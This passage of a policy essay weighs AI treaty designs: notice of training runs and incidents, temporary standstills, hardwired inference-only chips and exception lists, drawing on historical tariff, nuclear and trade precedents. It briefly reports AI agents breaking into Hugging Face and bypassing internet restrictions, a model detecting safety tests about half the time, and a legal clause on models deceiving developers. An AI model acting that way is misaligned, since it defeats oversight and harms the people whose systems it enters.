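|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model duties since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | The model, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will; serious incidents "without undue delay" | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days; within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent case, a suitable authority such as the police |
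| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| US Executive Order 14110, 2023 to January 2025 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; owners of clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second | Planned and continuing training; the existence, size and location of clusters | US Department of Commerce |

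Of the three current laws, only the EU's can require notice before training begins. A company planning a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP knows from the start that it will pass 10²⁵, so the two-week deadline for notifying can pass before training starts. The company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Act gives the Commission no general power to forbid the training. The Commission publishes a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

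California and New York concentrate on later stages and do not require advance notice of the run. California's law would require the developer of the hypothetical model to publish a report when releasing it, and also requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Executive Order 14110 required advance notice and would have covered this run, but not the cluster, which at about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second was below the order's speed threshold. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, which shows how quickly a domestic source of information can disappear when it depends on an executive order.

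The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. In California, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that breaks into a company's systems without hurting anyone falls outside that clause. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but it excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit the deception and requires evidence of increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether falsified logs during a cybersecurity exercise qualify. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets firmer deadlines for initial reports, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to a person's health.

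The US government may receive more information than these statutes suggest. The Center for American Progress describes a nonpublic "voluntary framework" that followed an executive order of 2 June 2026 and, in its view, works as a secret licensing system for American frontier models. If so, the government already has some of the information it would need for a notice to China. China requires companies to register many public generative-AI services with its internet regulator, but that duty depends on the kind of service and has no compute threshold. A shared notice would need a common set of fields, because US records would start with a training run and Chinese records with a product.

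### From notice to permission

The MIRI draft on the *If Anyone Builds It* website sets out a procedure that begins with a notice and ends with a licence for training runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, the range below its ban. Under *Article IV*, a party must report each of these runs to the treaty's agency, the ISIA, before training starts, whether the government or a private company conducts it.

The report includes all the training code and an estimate of total computation. ISIA staff also get supervised access to the data, and the agency can refuse the run if that access is insufficient. The run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, but the agency can extend its review any number of times by giving notice that it needs more time. A party can appeal against excessive delay to the agency's director or its Executive Council. Once training begins, the agency may monitor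 it and ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the model), including the finished model. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour, the agency can pause that run or a whole class of runs until it considers them safe.

The silence rule protects a developer if the agency loses the file, but not if the agency opposes the project and keeps extending the review. The developer can then only appeal. The order to pause would often be weaker than it looks. At 40% of their full speed, 40,000 H100s could complete the largest run in the reporting band in under 18 hours, perhaps before anyone had examined a checkpoint, so oversight of quick runs depends mainly on the review before training.

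Confidentiality also has to be much tighter than for an ordinary notice, because the agency holds material that a competitor could use directly. Article IV forbids the agency to share information about declared runs unless it decides that a run violates the treaty. It must then give every party enough information to judge for itself. Even if the agency guarded its files well, a developer planning an unusual method might still fear that an inspector would remember it.

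Drafters could turn Article IV into a notification clause by removing the powers to refuse, extend and pause. They would keep the report and the 30-day period, which would then give the recipient time to read the report. They could also drop the requirement to provide the code and data, since a recipient with no right to decide has little need to inspect them.

### Tariffs, reactors and missiles

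Small trading states tried prior notice in 1930, after the League of Nations' tariff truce of that March failed to take hold. In August, a Norwegian official, Rolf Andvord, suggested to his foreign minister that four like-minded countries, Norway, Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands, promise not to raise customs duties without due notice, so that the others could object and discuss the increase. Their ministers met outside Geneva in September, Norway circulated a draft in October, and the four signed the Oslo Convention with Belgium and Luxembourg on 22 December.

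The negotiation took about four months, but the convention came into force only in early 1932. By then, Britain had left the gold standard and governments across Europe were turning to import quotas and currency controls, which notice of customs duties hardly covered. A member could also comply fully while raising its tariffs, as the others feared, and members did so as the Depression deepened. The convention nevertheless created a group that kept meeting. In 1937, its members went further and agreed at The Hague not to impose new quotas on a range of one another's goods, but they let that arrangement lapse after a year.

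The nuclear-accident convention took less time because a disaster had just shown the need for it. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September. It entered into force on 27 October because it required only the consent of three states and a 30-day wait.

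A party must "forthwith" notify, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, states that may be physically affected. The first message covers what happened, when and exactly where. Later messages add the suspected cause, the weather, radiation measurements and the protective steps taken. The sender may mark information as confidential, and affected states may ask for more details. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

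Compliance has sometimes been hard to judge, because the duty applies only if a release could matter for the radiological safety of another state. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied being the source and no state reported an accident. The concentrations in other countries were too low to endanger health, so Russia could argue that even a real accident would not have required a notice. A duty to report "serious" AI incidents would similarly let the government with the most reason to stay silent decide whether an incident was serious enough to report.

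On 31 May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement, effective the same day, to notify each other at least 24 hours before every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area, and stays valid for four days in case the launch is delayed. It doesn't reveal the missile's design or the purpose of the test, and the recipient cannot object. Because the duty covers every such launch, neither side has to decide whether a launch is serious enough to report.

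Both countries have largely kept to it. When Russia suspended the New START arms treaty in February 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. That same year, War on the Rocks recounts, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a successor to the Helsinki Final Act's promises about military activities. This makes sense for Russia, because advance notice of a missile test protects it from an American misreading of the launch, while information about its forces helps an adversary during a war.

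Arrangements such as the Vienna Document are called confidence-building measures, and War on the Rocks classes the US–China channel as one too. These voluntary steps make rivals more transparent to each other without limiting their weapons. An early example was the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963. Before it, according to Lawfare, the Soviet ambassador relied on a telegraph runner to carry urgent messages. The hotline later helped the two governments avoid miscalculation during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987, they agreed to set up permanent nuclear risk reduction centres, which they came to use for missile notifications, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. An AI channel could likewise begin as a new category of message for an office already staffed around the clock, though Washington and Beijing would have to build most of that routine themselves.

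### What notice can and cannot do

Speed is the best argument for notification. Leaders can agree on a narrow duty and put it into effect at once, as they did with the missile agreement, whereas the Oslo states waited more than a year for ratification. Notification also imposes little burden, at least if the form is short and a developer's plans already contain most of the information.

After two years, notices would also give governments a record they now lack of how many large runs each country conducts, how long the runs take and how often forecasts prove wrong. Negotiators could use that record to choose a compute threshold for a standstill. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the most realistic near-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home. *Before the first AI crisis*,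 by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), also calls for regular talks before an emergency.

The habit might not hold. A separate War on the Rocks article on crisis communication finds that Washington and Beijing have negotiated several such links, but that Beijing rarely uses them in a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, for instance, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Call me maybe*, a brief investigation of hotlines written for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, found little empirical evidence about how well they work and high uncertainty about their effect. Lack of use is also hard to interpret, since it may mean that nobody trusted the hotline or that nothing serious happened.

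Secrecy is a stronger objection to notices of training runs than to notices of incidents. CBS News reports that Trump, asked about cooperation after the September summit, said that the United States was leading and that he was "not looking to open it up". A rival would learn even from a good short form that a large run was coming. If Beijing learned that an American company was about to train with three times as much computation as any Chinese one, it might speed up its own projects, in which case the notice would intensify the race it was meant to calm. Importers do much the same when a government announces a tariff increase in advance, bringing in as much as they can before it takes effect.

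Incident notices offer the sender a better balance of benefit and risk, because admitting an accident can prevent retaliation. But they can expose a company to lawsuits and embarrass a government, and the first report will often be wrong. A drafter could reduce these risks by allowing provisional notices that nobody may treat as an admission of liability.

Some critics worry that talks about notification will replace restraint. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself, and the Center for American Progress considers proposals for AI companies to police themselves and share information insufficient after the summer's incidents. The Oslo group's history suggests that notification need not stop members from attempting more. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed in 1932 to cut tariffs among themselves, but the plan failed because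 Britain, which was outside the group, would not give up its right to the same treatment.

A duty to give notice of training runs is most useful to a government that can act on the warning. With 30 days' notice of a 90-day run, it has about four months before the model is finished. It can use that time to repair weak computer systems, prepare its own tests and ask the other government what safeguards the developer has planned. None of this stops the run, so a government that thinks the model is too dangerous to build would need a limit on training.

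## Temporary standstills

A standstill requires less of governments than a permanent ban, because each party keeps what it already has and only postpones the next step. Governments that disagree about whether anyone can make advanced AI safe might still agree to wait two years. But a halt with known start and end dates also gives every party a reason to hurry before it starts and to prepare for its end. Both happened when governments suspended nuclear tests in 1958, and an earlier tariff truce had included terms meant to prevent the rush.

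### What stops and what continues

Participants in a 2023 online debate about pausing AI disagreed about whether a pause was possible or desirable, but they roughly agreed on its outline, according to Scott Alexander's summary, *Pause For Thought*. Governments would ban models trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as the amount used for GPT-4, and leave smaller models alone or license them. They would monitor high-performance chips at home and deny them to countries that did not join the pause.

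That outline leaves open which country's current level the treaty freezes. Suppose the leading country's largest run so far used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and its rival's used 3 × 10²⁵. A common ceiling at the leader's level would let the rival quadruple its largest run during the freeze. If each country instead had to stay at its own level, the treaty would make the fourfold gap binding, and the rival would have little reason to sign. A ceiling well below both levels would avoid this dispute, but both countries would have to stop work they are already doing.

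MIRI's halt takes the last approach and limits research as well as training. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime built on this halt, in which owners move all large clusters into monitored data centres and new chips go only to those centres. Krueger (2026) argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that stopping AI is possible but that governments need to target the chips.

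People could keep using existing models under all these designs. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026) that a pause would slow the training of the next models while current ones continued to serve customers, and one expected no material slowdown in the companies' growth. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could enforce a short domestic pause by requiring companies to spend all their computation on answering outside users, which would leave none for training. But *The Closing Window* says that if somebody had already built a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor inference too, including on small clusters able to run that model.

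The think tank IFP proposes redirecting work instead of stopping it. Governments would identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Past a threshold, companies would have incentives to move chips and staff from that research to other work, such as wider use of existing AI. This would cost companies less than leaving data centres idle, but they could still continue the research, and another government could not easily tell whether they had made the shift.

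### The start date and unfinished runs

Companies will usually know months ahead that a halt is coming, because governments can't negotiate one in secret for long. With 60 days' warning, the 40,000 chips in the earlier example could perform about 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations, two thirds of the planned run. Drafters can reduce the incentive to rush by choosing an earlier reference date, such as the day the talks became public. The treaty would then forbid anyone to use or further train a model whose training passed the ceiling after that date. A company could still finish its run during the negotiations, but it would be using over a billion dollars' worth of equipment to make a product it could not sell.

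A run that began in good faith before the reference date is harder to handle. Letting the developer finish it rewards whichever country started first, while ordering the developer to delete the half-trained model destroys work that may be harmless. A compromise would be to stop the run and store the latest checkpoint under seal, so that the developer loses time but keeps its investment. The seal would have to be effective in both countries, since a half-trained frontier model is already useful and its owner would have a head start when the halt ended.

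Proposed lengths range from weeks to decades, which is how long MIRI's halt might last. The open letter of March 2023 asked for at least six months. A few months may be enough to repair a known fault, such as a test environment that agents can escape, but nobody can promise to solve an open scientific problem by a date set in a treaty. The drafters also have to choose what happens if the parties do nothing by the last day. If the halt lapses by default, any party that wants to resume training can refuse to extend it, whereas if the halt continues by default, that party has to take the blame for ending it.

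### Pauses that begin with a failed test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) ties the start and end of a pause to events rather than calendar dates. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development and notifies the other developers, who pause related work. The developers then analyse the discovered capability, put precautions in place and resume only when they have met certain safety conditions. They could do this voluntarily or by contract, or a law could require it.

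When a pause begins only if a test gives a reason for it, nobody knows when the next one will come, so companies can't plan to rush work through beforehand. Harmless work can also continue until then. But the pause depends entirely on the test, which a developer can choose to run late or badly. Models that can recognize a test make this problem worse. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that in safety tests of OpenAI's Astra, the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. A pass in those cases may show only how the model performs when it knows it is being tested.

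"Related work" is also hard to apply between rival states. If an American model turned out to be able to sabotage power grids, a Chinese company a year behind would have to stop developing a capability it did not yet have, on a competitor's word. The two governments could make this tolerable by agreeing in advance which failed test stops which activity. Otherwise, they would have to negotiate after each failed test while training continued.

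### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. The statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the paper, explained the idea in the Nautilus interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Under this pause, factories would make "inference-only" chips instead of chips that can train new frontier models. Frontier training would stop for perhaps ten years, while people kept using existing models on the new chips.

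Training requires working out a correction for every weight, which inference does not, and an inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for that. Designers could also make the chip run only models that had passed a safety review. In that case, an AI system could not use the chip to train a successor either.

One version would use chips with an approved model's architecture and weights fixed in the silicon. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday point out in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (carried in English by Mint) that such chips exist but are unattractive while a better model appears every few months. A pause would remove that drawback. The newsletter *Hardwired* describes a chip from the Toronto company Taalas that contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. Taalas claims about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, though no independent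 tests had appeared when the newsletter was written. At the same density, a one-trillion-parameter model would need about 125 of these chips. The chip also has a little ordinary memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify the model, so even this design allows some changes to what the model can do.

Many chips now sold for inference would still be too useful for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that users could probably repurpose some of them, such as Amazon's Inferentia, without much effort. It rates developing chips that are inefficient enough at training as moderately feasible, within one to four years. During those years, the old chips would still be in data centres, so governments would have to register nearly all of them and check that they were not being used for training, then retire them as replacements arrived.

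Fithian thinks scale makes this manageable. He told Nautilus that Astra probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips, and that a cheat would have to hide an effort at least that large while pretending to use the chips for something else. He also said that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. These are good reasons to expect a short pause to hold. A ten-year pause is more vulnerable to cheating because a small number of hidden chips could run for longer. If Astra took five months on 100,000 chips, the same training would take just over four years on 10,000 hidden chips. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a developer who began two years into the pause would need only about six months on those 10,000 chips. The pause would probably slow that improvement, but chip controls alone would not stop it. The Mint article partly accepts this point, since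 it makes the possible length of a pause depend on how quickly training efficiency improves.

Their analysis assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other is pausing, so it helps assess whether such an agreement could work but is much less useful for judging whether the two governments would make one. Holliday said political willingness might be the hardest part. The Mint article adds that the developers of the approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them, and that internationally run "scientific preserves" might keep some training-capable chips for open research.

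| Design | What starts it | What stops | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coordinated Pausing* | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | Certain work at that developer, then related work at others | Until developers meet safety conditions |
| MIRI's halt | A treaty led by the United States and China | Large training runs and research that raises general capability | Potentially decades |
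| Hardwired pause | An agreement that includes the United States and China | Frontier training and production of training-capable chips | Perhaps ten years |
| AI Futures Project's first option | A US government order | Improvement of frontier models, including internal ones | Until rules for resuming are ready |

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a narrower pause. For two weeks, the company stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In early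 September it began releasing Astra, although, according to 80,000 Hours, outside testers had told the company they could not establish whether the model was safe.

Later that month, OpenAI announced a much broader halt after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. The halt covered all other training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, and their use with tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). A treaty that froze only training would have let tool use continue, though an agent with tools can do harm without any change to its weights.

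Anthropic's halts were also partial. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company announced that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two more steps (summarised in Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The company is also delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Neither step by itself prevents Anthropic from doing more post-training on its existing models.

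Each company chose what to stop based on its own problem and decided for itself when to resume. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, considers this freedom an advantage. A company can define a pause in terms of its existing teams, which disrupts other work less than a common rule would, and move its staff to safety research and products. It could stop only its frontier runs, or stop its small-scale capability research too. It would resume if nobody else paused. In a treaty, this freedom is a weakness because two governments could each announce a "pause" and stop entirely different things.

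Competition also makes it harder for one company to pause alone. 80,000 Hours observes that each week a company holds back, a rival can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds that money already committed creates further pressure. The Information estimates that Anthropic's computing agreements over the eleven months to August 2026 are worth up to $517 billion. Past pauses lasted weeks, so they are weak evidence of how long a company would hold out while a competitor overtook it.

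Amodei still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has also published a plan for a temporary pause by both countries, which Semafor describes as a chance for the industry to build safeguards. The disagreement is about how long safety work will take. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than the American lead would last.

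### The tariff truce of 1930

In September 1929, the British trade minister, William Graham, proposed to the League of Nations Assembly that governments stop raising tariffs for two years. The *Commercial Convention* that 18 European states negotiated at Geneva, dated 24 March 1930, kept little of this freeze. But it began by barring every party from using its right to end its bilateral trade treaties with the others before 1 April 1931. Many of those treaties capped tariffs on particular goods, so keeping the treaties in force kept those caps in place.

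Tariff obligations differed by group. Great Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Portugal seldom fixed their rates by treaty, so the first article did little to limit their tariffs. They therefore promised not to raise protective duties above their level on the day of signature or introduce new ones. They could still raise duties meant for revenue, but if an increase seriously hurt another party, that party could leave the convention at a month's notice.

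The remaining parties could raise any duty that a treaty did not fix. They had to give 20 days' notice where possible, and a party likely to be harmed had two months to ask for "friendly negotiations". If two months of talks produced nothing, the injured party could leave the agreement, either altogether or only in relation to the state that had raised its duties. It might have to wait five months before it was free to respond to the increase. If its departure upset the balance for other parties, they could leave too. A real freeze applied to five countries, several known for low tariffs, while the others accepted something closer to a duty to notify and consult.

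Even these terms came with exceptions for particular countries. France declared that products covered by two of its laws, from 1897 and 1929, fell under the convention's urgency clause, so it could raise duties on them without prior notice or talks. Italy claimed the same freedom whenever its government changed duties by an emergency act with legislative character, which left the choice largely to the government. Austria excluded its treaties with Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and Britain, France and the Netherlands excluded their colonies wholly or in part. Each reservation had some local reason, but together they made it hard for a government considering ratification to tell what it would receive in return.

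The drafters expected that countries might try to evade the convention or rush to raise tariffs before ratifying it. Because import bans and quotas can also keep goods out, Article VI committed the parties not to make those restrictions worse. Article XI forbade any measure designed to evade the convention, though no court or committee could rule on what counted. Tariffs were measured from the day of signature, so at least the five countries under a real freeze had nothing to gain from raising them before ratification. Poland wanted further assurance and announced in April that it would ratify only if other states made no important changes to the tariffs of 1 April that could harm Polish exports in the meantime.

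The timetable undid much of this care. The convention was to last one year from 1 April 1930, but governments had until 1 November to ratify it, and those that had ratified would meet only after that to set the date it took effect. At least seven of the twelve months would pass before the convention bound anyone. A party could announce by 1 February that it would leave in April; otherwise the convention would continue for six months at a time.

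The United States, which was outside the convention, raised its tariffs sharply in June 1930 with the Smoot–Hawley Act, and the Depression increased demand for protection everywhere. By November, too few states had ratified the convention for the meeting to bring it into force. A second session in March 1931 also failed, two weeks before the original year ran out. Britain, which would have accepted the strict freeze, adopted a general tariff early in 1932. A one-year AI standstill with the same procedure for entry into force would protect nobody during the months when companies had most reason to hurry.

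### The nuclear-test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing an agreement. The Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests. In August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union also refrained. The suspension would begin on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva.

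All three countries used the interval to test. The United States set off 37 nuclear explosions in Nevada in the seven weeks before the deadline. The Soviet Union resumed at the end of September and fired its last two shots on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had begun. Countries conducted 116 tests in 1958, more than in any earlier year. Eisenhower kept to the halt despite the two late tests. This was probably wise, since a strict reading would have ended the moratorium in its first week.

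For nearly 34 months after that, none of the three is known to have tested a bomb. That is a considerable success for an exchange of statements with no inspectors. But weapons work continued. From early 1960, Los Alamos carried out small experiments in which fission released less energy than a pound of explosive, and in some cases no more than a few grams' worth. American officials did not regard these as nuclear tests. An AI developer under a ban on large training runs could similarly use hundreds of small ones to perfect a method for use once the ban ended. France, which was not part of the arrangement, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

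The commitment also became looser with each renewal. Eisenhower extended it to the end of 1959 and then declared the United States free to resume, promising only to give notice first. In July 1961, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists to prepare for new tests. His government announced the decision at the end of August, tested on 1 September, and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet test but did not begin a new atmospheric series until April 1962. The Soviet Union had broken no treaty, and its preparations gave it a head start of several months.

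A ban on training runs alone would leave AI developers free to prepare for them by assembling chips, data and code. *AI breakout time* proposes limiting how many training-capable chips each party may keep. The limit is modelled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which restricted Iran's enrichment equipment and stocks so that it would have needed about a year to produce enough material for one bomb. An H100 at 40% of full speed performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year. To ensure that a party would need at least a year to complete a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the treaty would have to leave it no more than about 9,500 such chips under its sole control. The leading companies own far more than that, which is why the hardwired pause would retire the old chips rather than only forbid one use of them.

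### Customs duties on electronic transmissions

Members of the World Trade Organization began a standstill in May 1998, when they declared that they would continue their "current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions". This covered products such as software and music sent over the internet. Hardly any government had a tariff on these, so the standstill did not require members to give up tariffs they were using or any domestic industry to stop operating.

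WTO members meant their 1998 moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions to last until their next ministerial conference. That conference, in Seattle in 1999, collapsed without renewing it, but members kept observing it and formally extended it at Doha in 2001. They extended it repeatedly for more than two decades, usually for about two years at a time, and renewal became a bargaining chip. India and South Africa objected that physical goods once subject to duty, such as discs and books, now crossed borders as untaxed files. Rashmi Banga, in a 2019 paper for the UN's trade and development body, put developing countries' potential loss of tariff revenue at about $10 billion a year, while economists at the OECD found the losses to be small.

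World Trade Organization members never settled whether their moratorium on customs duties on "electronic transmissions" covered only the sending of data or also the content sent, such as a film or program. Indonesia took the narrower view and in 2018 created tariff categories for digital goods at a zero rate, so that it could later charge duties by raising the rate. Many other governments taxed the same sales through value-added tax or digital services taxes, which the moratorium did not cover. The 2024 conference in Abu Dhabi extended the moratorium but set it to expire at the next conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first. Continuing it beyond the Yaoundé conference of March 2026 required a new consensus among more than 160 members, any of which could block it.

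The moratorium lasted so long partly because complying with it was such a small burden on any given day. A frontier-training standstill would impose large, visible burdens from the first day, and each extension would give governments an opportunity to say that they wanted to leave or wanted something else.

### Whether a pause stores up a jump

Critics of pausing expect progress held back during a halt to arrive all at once when it ends. Suppose the world's stock of training chips doubles each year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At the end of a two-year halt, developers could train with 36 times the effective computation they had at the start, counting better algorithms as extra operations. Society would then have to absorb in one step changes that would otherwise have come in several. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning from the AI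 Futures Project that unused computation could make progress very fast once an agreement ended.

One reply is to freeze the inputs to training as well as the runs themselves. If no new training-capable chips appear in those two years, the 36-fold gain falls to ninefold, all of it from algorithms, and restrictions on research would reduce it further. The hardwired pause would also retire old chips, leaving less training hardware at the end than at the beginning. Developers would have to wait for factories to switch back, which would spread out the restart. A treaty could also lift its ceiling in steps, but the first step would have to be about a ninth of the old figure to keep the first new models no more capable than the last old ones.

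Another reply is that a jump may be less dangerous than the critics assume. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* presents a mathematical model in which part of the danger comes from each month spent with a hazardous AI system and part from each step up in capability. A pause adds months with the current system, but computing capacity keeps growing in the meantime, so the developer later spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels. In the model, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.03 to the accumulated hazard while the developer waits and avoids 0.20 afterwards. The advantage shrinks as the system on hold becomes more dangerous, and a pause that begins after about month 13 raises the total risk.

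This result assumes that moving twice as fast only doubles the hazard per month of climbing, which critics would dispute. If haste makes each step disproportionately dangerous, because nobody has time to study one model before the next arrives, catching up could add more risk than the pause removed. The paper acknowledges this, citing Trammell and Aschenbrenner. Its case for pausing early, while the model on hold is still fairly safe, seems stronger than its case for exact dates.

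*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also lets computation grow during a pause. In its model, this growth weakens the agreement itself, because a party that cheats late can advance faster than one that cheats early. Even so, shared pauses do much better than unilateral ones. If the period of fastest AI progress would last 18 months at full speed, a 36-month pause that both sides obey leaves a 2.3% chance of global catastrophe. If the leader pauses alone, at the best moment and using the time for safety work, it can pause for only 12 months before the follower overtakes it, and the chance is 29%. If the period of fastest progress would last 36 months instead, the two figures rise to 10.3% and 49%. These percentages depend on the hazards the modellers chose, so the comparison between the two kinds of pause is more informative than either figure alone.

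Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that governments may keep extending a temporary pause because they are afraid to end it. The longer the pause lasts, the larger the jump in AI capabilities everyone expects when it ends. Repeated extensions would deny people the benefits of better AI indefinitely. Supporters of MIRI's proposed halt would openly accept a very long pause, but a government that had signed up for two years might not.

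Trade ministers repeatedly renewed their moratorium, though more out of convenience than fear. The nuclear powers had good reason to fear what would follow their moratorium on testing, but it still ended within three years, as soon as one of them decided that it had more to gain from testing. Barnett's outcome therefore needs all the leading AI powers to stay afraid at the same time, and each to believe that the others are.

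## Exception lists and carve-outs

A government that cannot accept a complete ban may sign one that exempts the activity it cares about most, but each exception keeps some of the unwanted conduct lawful. Drafters of a limit on frontier training could expect requests to exempt military work, safety research, particular national laboratories and perhaps a joint international laboratory. For each exception, they would have to decide who may claim it, how much training it covers and when it ends.

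The League of Nations' 1927 convention against import and export bans is a good model because it contains nearly every kind of exception. Many governments had kept wartime bans and licensing systems long after 1918. Under the convention, they would abolish these within six months of its entry into force and introduce no new ones, apart from the restrictions it allowed them to keep.

### The exceptions of 1927

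H.M. Stationery Office's official British edition of the *International Convention for the Abolition of Import and Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (1930) contains the convention, its protocol and a supplementary agreement of July 1928. Article 4 allows every party eight classes of restriction, including those concerning public security, public health, the arms trade and the protection of art treasures. A party may not apply them as a disguised restriction on trade or to discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same position.

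The last of the eight classes covers goods under a state monopoly, including any monopoly a government sets up later. A government could therefore escape the ban on restricting trade in a product by taking over that trade. An AI treaty that exempted state laboratories would create the same loophole, since a government could nationalise its leading developer.

When Chile signed in June 1928, it declared that other parties could not use the security exceptions to keep out its nitrate of soda, which farmers bought as fertiliser but which was also a raw material for explosives. AI chips also have both civilian and military uses, and a treaty that exempted "security" computing without defining it would leave each government to decide which computing qualified.

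Article 5 goes further and lets a party restrict any goods to protect its "vital interests" in extraordinary and abnormal circumstances. The party judges for itself whether the circumstances qualify, but it may keep the restriction only as long as they last.

Article 6 let named countries keep particular restrictions listed in an annex. Some of these exceptions were temporary, such as those that let nine countries, including Germany, France and Italy, keep restricting exports of scrap metal, and let Britain and Japan keep restricting imports of synthetic dyes. The parties accepted others, such as Egypt's limits on exporting pigeon manure and, in certain months, eggs, because they did little harm to other countries' trade. Romania's restriction on crude oil was put in this second group, although the protocol called oil very important to the world market and expressed confidence that Romania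 would lift the restriction when circumstances allowed. Romania apparently had enough bargaining power to get an exception that did not meet the test of little harm.

Governments could ask for more exceptions until 1 February 1928, but only for restrictions already in force on 8 November 1927, the convention's date. This stopped them from inventing new restrictions to bargain with. The other governments had until May to comment on the requests, and a meeting in July decided which to accept. It added exceptions for Bulgarian rose trees, Chilean mares and Estonian platinum, among others. The list grew from 23 entries for 13 countries to 33 entries for 18, out of 29 signatories. Chile and Sweden joined the countries with scrap-metal exceptions, probably because a country that allowed scrap exports while its competitors restricted theirs would end up supplying the competitors' steelworks.

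| Type | Who decides | Open or closed | When it ends | Check on abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General exceptions (Article 4) | Each party | Open to all, within eight classes | Never | No arbitrary discrimination or disguised restriction |
| Vital interests (Article 5) | Each party | Open to all, for any goods | With the emergency | No arbitrary discrimination |
| Temporary national exceptions (Article 6 and Annex) | The parties together | Closed list of countries and goods | When the circumstances that justified it end | Others may leave the convention if any remain after three years |
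| Harmless national exceptions (Article 6 and Annex) | The parties together | Closed list of countries and goods | No date, but no "perpetual recognition" | Must not harm other countries' trade |
| Later claims (Protocol) | The meeting of July 1928 | Closed after 1 February 1928 | As for the class it joins | The restriction must already have existed |

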